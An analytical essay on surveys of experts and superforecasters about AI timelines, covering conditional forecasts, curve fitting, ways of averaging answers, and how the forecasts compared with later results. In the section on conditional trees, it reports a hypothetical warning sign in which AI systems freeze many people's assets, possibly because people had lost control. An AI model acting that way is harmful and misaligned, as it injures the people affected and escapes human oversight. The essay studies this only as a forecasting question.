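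Without any assumption, the median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the figures were 20.5% and 18%. A superforecaster who gave both the 8% and the 18% forecasts could think the assumption had at most a 44% chance (8/18) of coming true, because a higher chance would push her unconditional forecast above 8%.

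The same arithmetic explains why another condition barely moved the forecasts. Respondents were asked to assume that AI would beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, but many already expected that by 2027. If someone is 90% sure of a condition and gives the acceleration a 20% chance, assuming the condition can raise her forecast to at most 0.2/0.9, or 22%.

The two groups differed far more about consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption in a single year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their written explanations suggest part of the reason is that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split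 on whether it did. Some of the apparent disagreement about consequences is therefore disagreement about what the condition implies. The medians are also fragile, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Karger and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Economists who departed from the written scenarios most often imagined faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. A forecast "given rapid progress" may therefore assume a wider gap between software and robotics than the scenario describes.

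### "If" and "and"

The chance of A if B happens is different from the chance that A and B both happen. If 20 cards in a pack of 100 are yellow and 10 of those have a circle, the chance of a circle if the card is yellow is 50%, and the chance of drawing a yellow card with a circle is 10%. In 2003 Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over asked people how likely sentences such as "if the card is yellow then it has a circle on it" were to be true of a card drawn at random. About half gave the chance of a circle if the card is yellow, and a large minority gave the chance that the card is yellow and has a circle.

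A forecaster who mistakenly gives the chance of the scenario and the outcome together will report a conditional probability that is too low, and never higher than her probability with nothing assumed. The typical superforecaster in METR's pilot, whose probability rose from 8% to 18% when the scenario was assumed, did not make this mistake. The economists could not make it, because they forecast a growth rate instead of a probability. The mistake is harder to rule out in ESPAI, whose respondents gave similar chances of an AI catastrophe with and without HLMI assumed. They may have taken HLMI's arrival for granted, or they may have answered both questions with the chance of HLMI and a catastrophe together.

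People often judge a more detailed event more probable, even though adding a requirement to an event can't make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. One of their experiments used 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

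A scenario several paragraphs long, with prize-winning novels and robots that fix the plumbing, might seem more likely because of its details. But respondents only had to judge which scenario would match the world best, so an extra detail doesn't necessarily make a scenario less likely. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a random half of respondents a two-sentence version. Asking for counts instead of percentages might also reduce it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in percentages, 65% of people committed the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of traits to be more common than one of those traits alone. When they asked how many of 100 men would fit each description, only 25% did.

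### Forecasts that nobody can score

A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance thinks there is an 86% chance that her forecast for that scenario will never be checked. Accuracy prizes would also motivate her less, because a $100 prize is worth at most $14 to her when she writes the forecast. Karger and colleagues instead offered prizes for the best written explanations. They also asked for near-term forecasts, such as the US unemployment rate in March 2026, which can show who forecasts well in general but not whose rapid-progress forecasts are right.

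Metaculus uses conditional pairs, which ask for the chance of A if B happens and the chance of A if it doesn't. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives the example of a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, with and without the search engine Bing reaching 5% of the market by March 2024. One of the two conditions has to come true, so half of every pair can be scored. A survey could also ask for the chance that A and B both happen, which can always be scored, and divide that by the chance of B. But this makes the calculation vulnerable to the conjunction fallacy again.

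Even a pair of conditional forecasts can take a very long time to score. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find earlier events that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. A question counts as informative if its answer is uncertain and likely to change a person's mind. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

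One question concerned a warning sign by 2030, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and at 13.4 times that, a little over 3%, if the warning sign appeared. To be consistent, someone with those estimates can give the warning sign at most a 1/13.4, or 7.5%, chance of appearing. The researchers built this limit into the survey software, which prompted people to revise answers that broke it, and they followed up with anyone whose answers still did. McCaslin and colleagues warn that asking for conditional probabilities is a relatively new practice "with many wrinkles still to be ironed out".

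Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the indicators on the site, each paired with the extinction question. The series closes in July 2100, but forecasters can check long before then whether these warning signs appeared and whether people who said they would change their minds did so.

### "If" is not "because"

A conditional forecast shows what someone would expect after learning that an event had happened, not what the event would cause. McCaslin and colleagues allowed both causal links and links that only provide evidence in their trees. For example, an AI system freezing people's assets might make extinction more likely, or it might only reveal that people had already lost control. Preventing the freeze would reduce the risk in the first case but could leave it unchanged in the second.

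This distinction affects one of the best-known figures from the economic survey. Economists expected 55.0% of US adults to be in the labor force in 2050 under the rapid scenario and 59.2% under the slow one, compared with 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues multiplied the 4.2-point difference by about 270 million adults to get 11 million people, which they round in their abstract to 10 million lost jobs "attributable to AI". They explain in a footnote that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's effect. For example, a long economic boom could pay for faster AI research and also draw people into work, in which case the gap would understate AI's effect.

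In other questions in the same survey, respondents estimated the causal effects of six policies, with instructions to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. The median economist thought a federal job guarantee would raise the share of adults in the labor force in 2030 by one percentage point overall and by two under rapid progress. Without those instructions, a respondent might have reasoned that a government would guarantee jobs only in a severe slump, and so forecast fewer people in work if the policy passed.

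One of the earliest surveys to compare timelines under different assumptions took place at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report asking 21 attendees when AI would reach milestones such as passing a Turing test, with and without a large increase in funding. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of passing the test by 2040, and assuming the extra funding changed the dates by only a few years. The increase was meant to be $100 billion, but because of a typing error some respondents saw $1 billion. Baum and colleagues concluded that the experts were skeptical about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

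Respondents who were asked to imagine $100 billion had to judge what the money would do. They might have moved their dates much further if they had learned that somebody had really spent $100 billion, because investors don't usually spend that much without promising results. An estimate cited by Karger and colleagues puts the 2025 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $448 billion. Not all of it went to AI, but much of it followed the success of language models, which would have been news to the attendees in 2009.

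Policymakers usually need to know what effect an action would have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, because a 20% forecast alone doesn't show whether an action would change the probability. The recommendation is sound only if the question asks forecasters to imagine the action happening regardless of what would normally prompt it. Otherwise, their answers will also reflect what they infer about the world from the fact that someone took the action.

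### Conditions that respondents are only told to assume

Respondents in these studies give both a probability for the condition and a forecast under it. ESPAI's respondents forecast only under the no-disruption clause, so researchers can't check the answers for coherence or tell whether respondents followed the instruction.

Suppose Maria thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 if nothing disrupts science, and that there is a 10% chance something will. The futures without a disruption contribute 45 percentage points (90% of 50%), and those with one can add at most 10. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2043 must therefore be between 45% and 55%, and below 50% if she thinks a disruption would delay HLMI. If she answered 35%, she must have misunderstood at least one of the three questions.

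The wording of the extra questions would also affect the result. Listing examples tends to raise estimates, as it did for causes of death, so a respondent asked about "a war, a pandemic or a ban on AI research" may well give a higher chance of disruption than one asked only about "a major disruption". The corrected date for HLMI would then be later.

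## How answers are combined and reported

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with three numbers per person. Grace and colleagues cleaned the answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. Their combined forecast was 2047, the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

Even cleaning the data required guesses about what respondents meant. Some typed a calendar year, such as 2033, when asked for a number of years, such as 10, so the analysts subtracted 2023 from every answer between 2000 and 3000. This would have turned a genuine answer of 2,500 years into 477. Small choices like this can change a published date. AI Impacts first gave 2059 as the 50% date from its 2022 survey, then revised it to 2060 after minor changes to the code and the cleaning.

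### Fitting a curve to three points

The analysts used a gamma curve, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and the shape k sets how it begins. With k = 1, the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year. With a larger k, the curve stays flat for a while before it climbs, which suits someone who thinks the machines need decades of work.

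A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. Maria, the invented respondent, gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 60 years for 90%. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years passes almost exactly through the first two points, but it reaches 90% after 53 years instead of 60. Fitting the curve therefore moves her 90% date from 2083 to 2076.

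The curves fit some people's answers much worse. The analysts chose k and θ to minimize the squared differences between the person's probabilities and the curve's. Adamczewski argues that this is the wrong measure, because a miss of a few points matters far more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. One respondent put a 90% chance on the milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, the same as for turning 50% into 60%, but the curve's odds are 777 times the person's. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

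Adamczewski then tried a measure that penalizes such misses, several other families of curves, and a flexible curve that passes through all three points exactly. None of these changed the average curve much. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones Adamczewski examined missed the person's 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point.

The test is less informative about people who think the machines may never arrive, because every alternative was an ordinary probability distribution, which also rises to 100%. Suppose a fifth of respondents believe the probability will never exceed 10%, and everyone else's curve eventually reaches 100%. The true average would level off at 82%. The average of the fitted curves keeps climbing, because the analysts' method gives the doubters a date for 50% and another for 90%. This has little effect on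 the 2047 date but a considerable effect on the far end of the curve.

### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. Some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities, so the combined date of 2047 differs from either group's own date.

The obvious alternative is to take the median (middle) probability for each year. Three more invented respondents, Priya, Omar and Lena, show how the two methods differ.

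| Year | Priya | Omar | Lena | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 5% | 90% | 1% | 32% | 5% |
| 2070 | 50% | 100% | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 2100 | 90% | 100% | 10% | 67% | 90% |

Both methods put the 50% date around 2070. But in 2040 Omar's high probability pulls the mean far above the median, and in 2100 Lena's low probability pulls it far below. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, full automation of labor (FAOL) and all four specific jobs in the survey. In each case the median curve starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the timing of the event look more certain.

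The choice between the mean and the median matters most for FAOL because one large group of respondents had curves near 0% for 2080 and 2100, and another had curves near 100%. When opinion is split like this, a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 of 100 people say 98% and the other 49 say 2%, the median is 98%. If two of the 51 switch to 2%, the median falls to 2%, while the mean falls only from 51% to 49%. Adamczewski preferred the median mainly for convenience and expressed very low confidence that it was an improvement.

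The mean of the years people typed is useless because the analysts had entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 answers would produce.

Some statisticians recommend averaging odds instead of probabilities, by multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. This gives answers near 0% or 100% more influence. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds-based average is 3.2%. If the first person changes to 0.1%, the ordinary mean drops only to about 5%, while the odds-based average drops to 1.0%. The odds method fails on the survey data because in almost any year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve can pull the average to the same extreme.

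Adamczewski got around this by capping extreme probabilities, and found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like an average of odds in which every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%. That discards much of what respondents said, which is odd for a survey that asked half of them specifically for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance. But someone who enters 0% for the next twenty years may be careless rather than certain, and the ordinary mean gives such answers little influence.

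### A narrow band around a wide spread

The best-known charts of the survey show a thin shaded band around the average curve. The analysts made it by repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the average each time. The band covers the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different random sample of respondents, not how much respondents disagree or how far the average might be from the truth.

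The width of such a band is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The number of HLMI answers rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, so the band should have become about half as wide even if respondents disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues point this out beside the chart and say that predictions had not converged.

Adamczewski says a band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart, and shows the middle half instead. The raw answers are just as scattered. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, 15% of respondents gave 10% or less and another 15% gave 95% or more. Yet when the 2023 survey asked how much respondents thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Many of them must have been wrong about the typical researcher or thought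 a difference of decades was small.

Grace and colleagues note that widely varying forecasts can still have an accurate average because individual errors may cancel out. This requires some forecasts to be too early and others too late. If a question's wording pushes everyone toward later dates, averaging the group's answers will not remove the resulting error.

### One date or two

AI Impacts publishes separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski recommends pooling both sets of answers into a single estimate and resampling the smaller FAOL group so that it counts as much as the HLMI group.

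| Curve | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's rewritten code, which gives a 50% date six years earlier than the published 2116. Far-off dates are evidently sensitive to details of the calculation.

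The pooled curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate curves. This results from the switch from mean to median, since a mean of the two groups would have to lie between them. Much of the apparent precision in the pooled dates comes from a method that Adamczewski has little confidence in, so a reader who sees only those dates might wrongly conclude that combining the questions had made the experts' view clearer.

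Adamczewski argues for pooling mostly because of how readers treat the results. People will remember one number however the results are reported, so publishing two lets them choose the one they like. The two definitions are also nearly identical, so a consistent person should give about the same date for both. AI Impacts already merges the answers of people who gave years with those of people who gave probabilities, which also differ greatly, so anyone who objects to merging in principle should object to the 2047 date too.

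That last argument is good but not decisive. Everyone agrees that answers in the two formats should match, because respondents give points on the same curve in both, but nobody has settled whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If respondents took them to be different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

The weights also have no obvious justification. The published curves give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and about a 17% chance of FAOL, so weighting the two curves equally gives about 34%. Counting each answer once would give about 40%, because more people answered the HLMI question. Using only two wordings is also arbitrary. If AI Impacts had added a question about "every project" or "every employer", the pooled date would have moved again.

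Pooling also makes the conditions harder to report clearly in a short sentence. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science, so only half the weight in the pooled forecast comes from answers conditional on that assumption.

The best defence of a middle figure is that it limits how far off a planner can be. If careful thought would bring respondents to either 2047 or 2116, and nobody knows which, then someone who plans around 2073 is at most 43 years off, while someone who picks the wrong original date is 69 years off. This makes the middle figure a sensible hedge for planners, but it is not evidence of what the experts believe.

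Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might prefer to call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. On this view, a person has an opinion about the date only if she would give roughly the same answer however the question was asked. If she would say 2047 to one form of the question and 2116 to another, she did not believe in any particular date before the survey, and the question partly created her answer. Adamczewski considers this a rather philosophical point and thinks some merging of answers is necessary to produce anything useful.

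Those who object to merging answers across question wordings seem right about the level of the forecasts and less right about their direction. Both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Respondents' views changed in response to a year of rapid progress, and the change shows up within each wording, without merging.

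### Which figures people repeat

To see which date readers take from the January 2024 preprint, Adamczewski checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing it. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Of the other thirteen, eleven gave no figures, one cited forecasts for two narrow tasks, and one cited the risk of extinction. The sample is small and Google Scholar doesn't list articles at random, but the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance. If readers were choosing whichever date suited their preconceptions, at least a few sceptics would probably have quoted only the FAOL date, 2116.

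Later work follows the same pattern and usually drops the conditions as well.

| Passage | HLMI date | FAOL date | Feasibility | No disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) | 2047 | None | Kept, as "can accomplish" | Dropped |
| Sentence in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) | 2027 for 10%, 2047 for 50% | None | Dropped | Dropped |
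| Summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | 2047 | 2116 | Dropped for HLMI, reversed for FAOL | Dropped |
| Headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* | 2047 | None | Dropped | Dropped |

The footnote is the most careful of the four. It repeats the definition almost word for word, including "better and more cheaply", and correctly attributes the date to the "aggregate respondent forecast", since 2047 comes from an average curve and not from a typical person's answer. The sentence in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* omits the cost requirement and describes the milestone as machines outperforming people in "all cognitive and physical tasks". That is a fair reading of "every task", but Grace and colleagues suspected that some HLMI respondents hadn't been thinking of physical work, so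 the paraphrase may attribute to those people a forecast they didn't make.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does better than most by giving both dates and warning that forecasts depend heavily on definitions, but it explains the later date incorrectly. Its summary says FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", whereas respondents had read "Think feasibility, not adoption". A later chapter uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, and says that replacing it with FAOL moved the dates by 69 years. No survey has compared those two definitions, and the 69-year gap is actually between forecasts for "every task" and forecasts for "all occupations".

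Both mistakes make the gap look sensible, because firms could plausibly take decades to deploy machines that already worked, and automating every job could plausibly take much longer than matching a typical person in most of them. A policymaker who reads the RAND summary would conclude that researchers expect a long delay between invention and use, and might plan for it, but the survey contains no forecast of use. Language models did most of the drafting, and the errors remained after fact-checking and human review.

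PYMNTS, a trade-news site, also replaced the 50% chance with "could arrive by 2047" in its headline. It covered the study when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it, and described the survey as released "this month". Readers would have had little reason to suspect that respondents had answered in October 2023, two years before the journal version came out.

### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

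In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and doesn't let them frame the issue themselves. Their own survey, which received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024, included an open question about the one thing that most worried respondents about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse.

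The complaint about hidden uncertainty applies more to the published headline than to the questionnaire. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, which records quite a lot about how unsure she is, and the spread between respondents is visible in the individual answers. This information is lost when analysts average the curves and writers quote one year. The complaint about framing is harder to answer. A researcher who thinks "every task" is a meaningless standard can't say so in the number boxes, and whatever she types will enter the average as a forecast.

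The open question shows what worries people most, but not how likely they think it is. Maria could put a 5% chance on human extinction and still name misinformation, because she is sure that misinformation is already happening. The 3% and ESPAI's median of 5% for an outcome such as extinction therefore measure different things and don't contradict each other.

Katja Grace had already answered a broader version of the objection, that AI experts have no technical basis for such predictions, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Grace replied that decisions about AI rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that a large group of fairly well-informed people often guesses better than whoever is making the decision. Grace also wrote that the forecasts are rough estimates and that their exact numbers shouldn't guide action. This is a reasonable defence of asking the questions, but a weaker defence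 of a date like 2047, which people quote because it looks precise.

Another criticism is that people who type 5% for the risk of extinction may mean something far smaller, since people tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box. Grace replies that someone whose estimate was 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, and that if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. This rules out rounding as an explanation, but not the possibility that people would have given lower answers if they had first seen the odds of rare events.

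Grace points to three safeguards in the design of the questions. The team tested the questions by having people think aloud while taking the survey, asks about the same topic in several ways, and has kept the wording almost identical from year to year. Grace lists inconsistency between framings first among the survey's weaknesses, and says the papers draw attention to it. But asking in several ways helps only readers who see all the results, and six of the seven articles in Adamczewski's count that gave a date reported only one result.

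Using identical wording lets AI Impacts measure how opinion changes, but it also preserves known flaws, such as the different last years on the HLMI and FAOL forms. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by giving a corrected wording to a random part of the sample and the old wording to the rest. Grace and colleagues did this for two questions in 2023. In one of them, on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they added work on biased models to the list of examples, and the answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.56). They did not change the definitions of HLMI and FAOL.

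## What the forecasts said and what happened

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) haven't arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts for them yet. But the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the combined forecast gave each of 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues expected the near-term milestones to show how reliable individual experts were. If one way of asking had produced more accurate forecasts for these tasks, that would be a reason to trust it on HLMI and FAOL too.

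### Poker, Atari and the other tasks of 2016

Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as reached by January 2022. A paper published in July 2019 reported that Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top players at Texas hold 'em poker. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the Atari milestone in March 2020. Both came earlier than the combined forecasts predicted, but how much earlier depends on how the analysts combined the answers.

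| Milestone | 50% date, median of people who gave years | 50% date, Grace and colleagues' average | 50% date, Zhang and colleagues' method | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | Mid-2019 | Early 2020 | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Mid-2026 | Early 2025 | Late 2033 | March 2020 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of each of the two numbers that define the curves, partly because earlier research had found this more accurate. Grace and colleagues had averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. For the same answers about Atari, the two methods gave dates more than eight years apart. Averaging the probabilities came closer to the truth for both milestones, but two milestones are far too few to judge a method by.

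The milestones that arrived came early, but the total number was, if anything, lower than forecast. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 answers implied about 3.9 milestones would be met by January 2022, and two were. The shortfall isn't statistically significant, because the 95% interval ran from one to seven.

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, in a post on AI Impacts' website and the Effective Altruism Forum. Levermore used the median answers of people who had given years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and rounded forecasts between two of these probabilities down to the lower one. Because ESPAI's "feasible" allows a lab up to a year for the work, Levermore compared forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved after 6.5. By a rough reading of the answers, respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be achieved. Levermore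 judged that ten had been, and thought the true number could be from seven to fifteen.

| Median chance by the cut-off, rounded down | Tasks | Judged to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Most of the penalty came from the six tasks that happened despite a forecast of only 10%, each of which adds 0.81 to the sum.

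Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. They got the total about right, but giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that happened, would have matched their score of 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the comparison is a little harsh. To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts had some sense of the order, but less than the single shuffle made it seem.

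Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Experts who answered in years had given even odds that AI would reach the *Angry Birds* milestone within four years and the laundry-folding milestone within five and a half, but Levermore counted neither as achieved.

Judges also disagreed about which milestones had been met. Levermore did not count the Atari milestone as met, though Zhang and colleagues had done so nearly a year earlier. The combined forecasts of ESPAI's own respondents could not settle such cases, because the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey and can't represent a task that machines have already mastered. The 2023 forecast therefore still put the poker milestone in the future.

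### What the 2016 record shows about the two formats

Levermore could score only the people who gave years. The other half had forecast nothing earlier than 2026, which was still three years off.

One of Levermore's tests comes close to a comparison, though. Stretching every forecast to 1.2 times its length worsened the Brier score to 0.25, and stretching to 1.5 times worsened it to 0.27. In 2016, people who gave probabilities put HLMI about 1.4 times as far away as people who gave years. If their forecasts for the narrow tasks were also that much later, they would have scored worse. But part of the increase comes from the rounding. Thirteen of the 32 tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years, so even the smaller stretch moves them past the 5.5-year cut-off and drops their forecasts below 10%. Shortening the forecasts also worsened the score, to 0.24 and 0.29.

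The people who gave probabilities did not always expect tasks to take longer than the people who gave years did. Levermore compared the two groups on ten tasks for which ten years was one of the three dates named by the people who gave years. For the same date, the people who gave probabilities gave a lower chance on five tasks, the same chance on three and a higher chance on two. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, their median chance within ten years was 27.5%.

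The people who gave probabilities were more cautious on five tasks. Levermore counted two of these as reached by early 2023: transcribing speech as well as a person can, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The other three were translating speech in a language learned from subtitled films, picking up any computer game in ten minutes, and writing a Top 40 song. The ten-year forecast period for all five ended in mid-2026, so someone could now score both halves of the 2016 sample on the same date.

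### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics have missed by much more. The surveys asked about three kinds of achievement.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier |
| Routinely prove, and think up, theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 |

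In July 2024, nine months after the 2023 survey, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. During 2025 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, rose from 2% to about 41%. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. The same month, Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a classic logic problem. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of the theory of hard computing problems had relied. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved using AI, 24 years before the date by which the 2023 respondents had given even odds of this happening.

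Whether each milestone has strictly been met depends on the wording. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 question about open problems required a machine to solve one "without more input from humans", so whether a proof made with AI qualifies depends on what people contributed. LEAP's question about the Millennium problems sets an easier standard, since it also counts AI that "substantially assists". But ESPAI's question is only about feasibility. A machine has found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm by itself, so it is hard to argue that the open-problem milestone is still decades away. The Putnam milestone, based on a test for undergraduates, is presumably feasible too. The theorem milestone is the least clear, because the machine must also choose the theorems, and the best-known results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed.

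The 2023 respondents also got the order of some events wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

Forecasters outside the survey also expected slower progress than occurred. Before the proof, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was that AI would solve a Millennium problem in July 2031, according to Metaculus' *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score*. The site also hosted a separate question, isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* At some point after mid-November 2025, about a year before the proof, forecasters there gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next one, so they still thought people would probably solve it first.

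If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% date 27 years away implies about an 8% chance within the first three years. One event that early is a mild surprise under the 2023 forecast. The whole sequence of results is more surprising, but most of them probably come from the same improvement in reasoning models, so they don't count as several independent surprises.

The mathematics forecasts don't clearly favour asking for years, either. In 2016, people who gave years had a median forecast of 50 years for a 50% chance of publishable theorems, and 35 years for the Putnam competition. The combined forecasts, 43 and 34 years, were slightly earlier and so closer to what happened.

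### Forecasts for the next year or two

Recent short-range forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high. In LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

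The miss is smaller than it looks because, as a reader's comment on the post explained, the test had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% means about two problems, and one model can quickly make it wrong by solving a few more.

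The institute had found the same tendency in its own earlier forecasts. A paper it released in September 2025 showed that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

In spring 2026, LEAP's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. METR's published results showed roughly the forecast rise in less than three weeks, whereas the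 panel had expected it to take about eight months.

The research organisation Epoch AI did the broadest check, reviewing forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress, had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
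| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

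The forecasters were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them a starting value that was too low. It was $4.7 billion and included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, whereas Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters multiplied the starting value by two or three. Tripling Epoch AI's estimate would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low.

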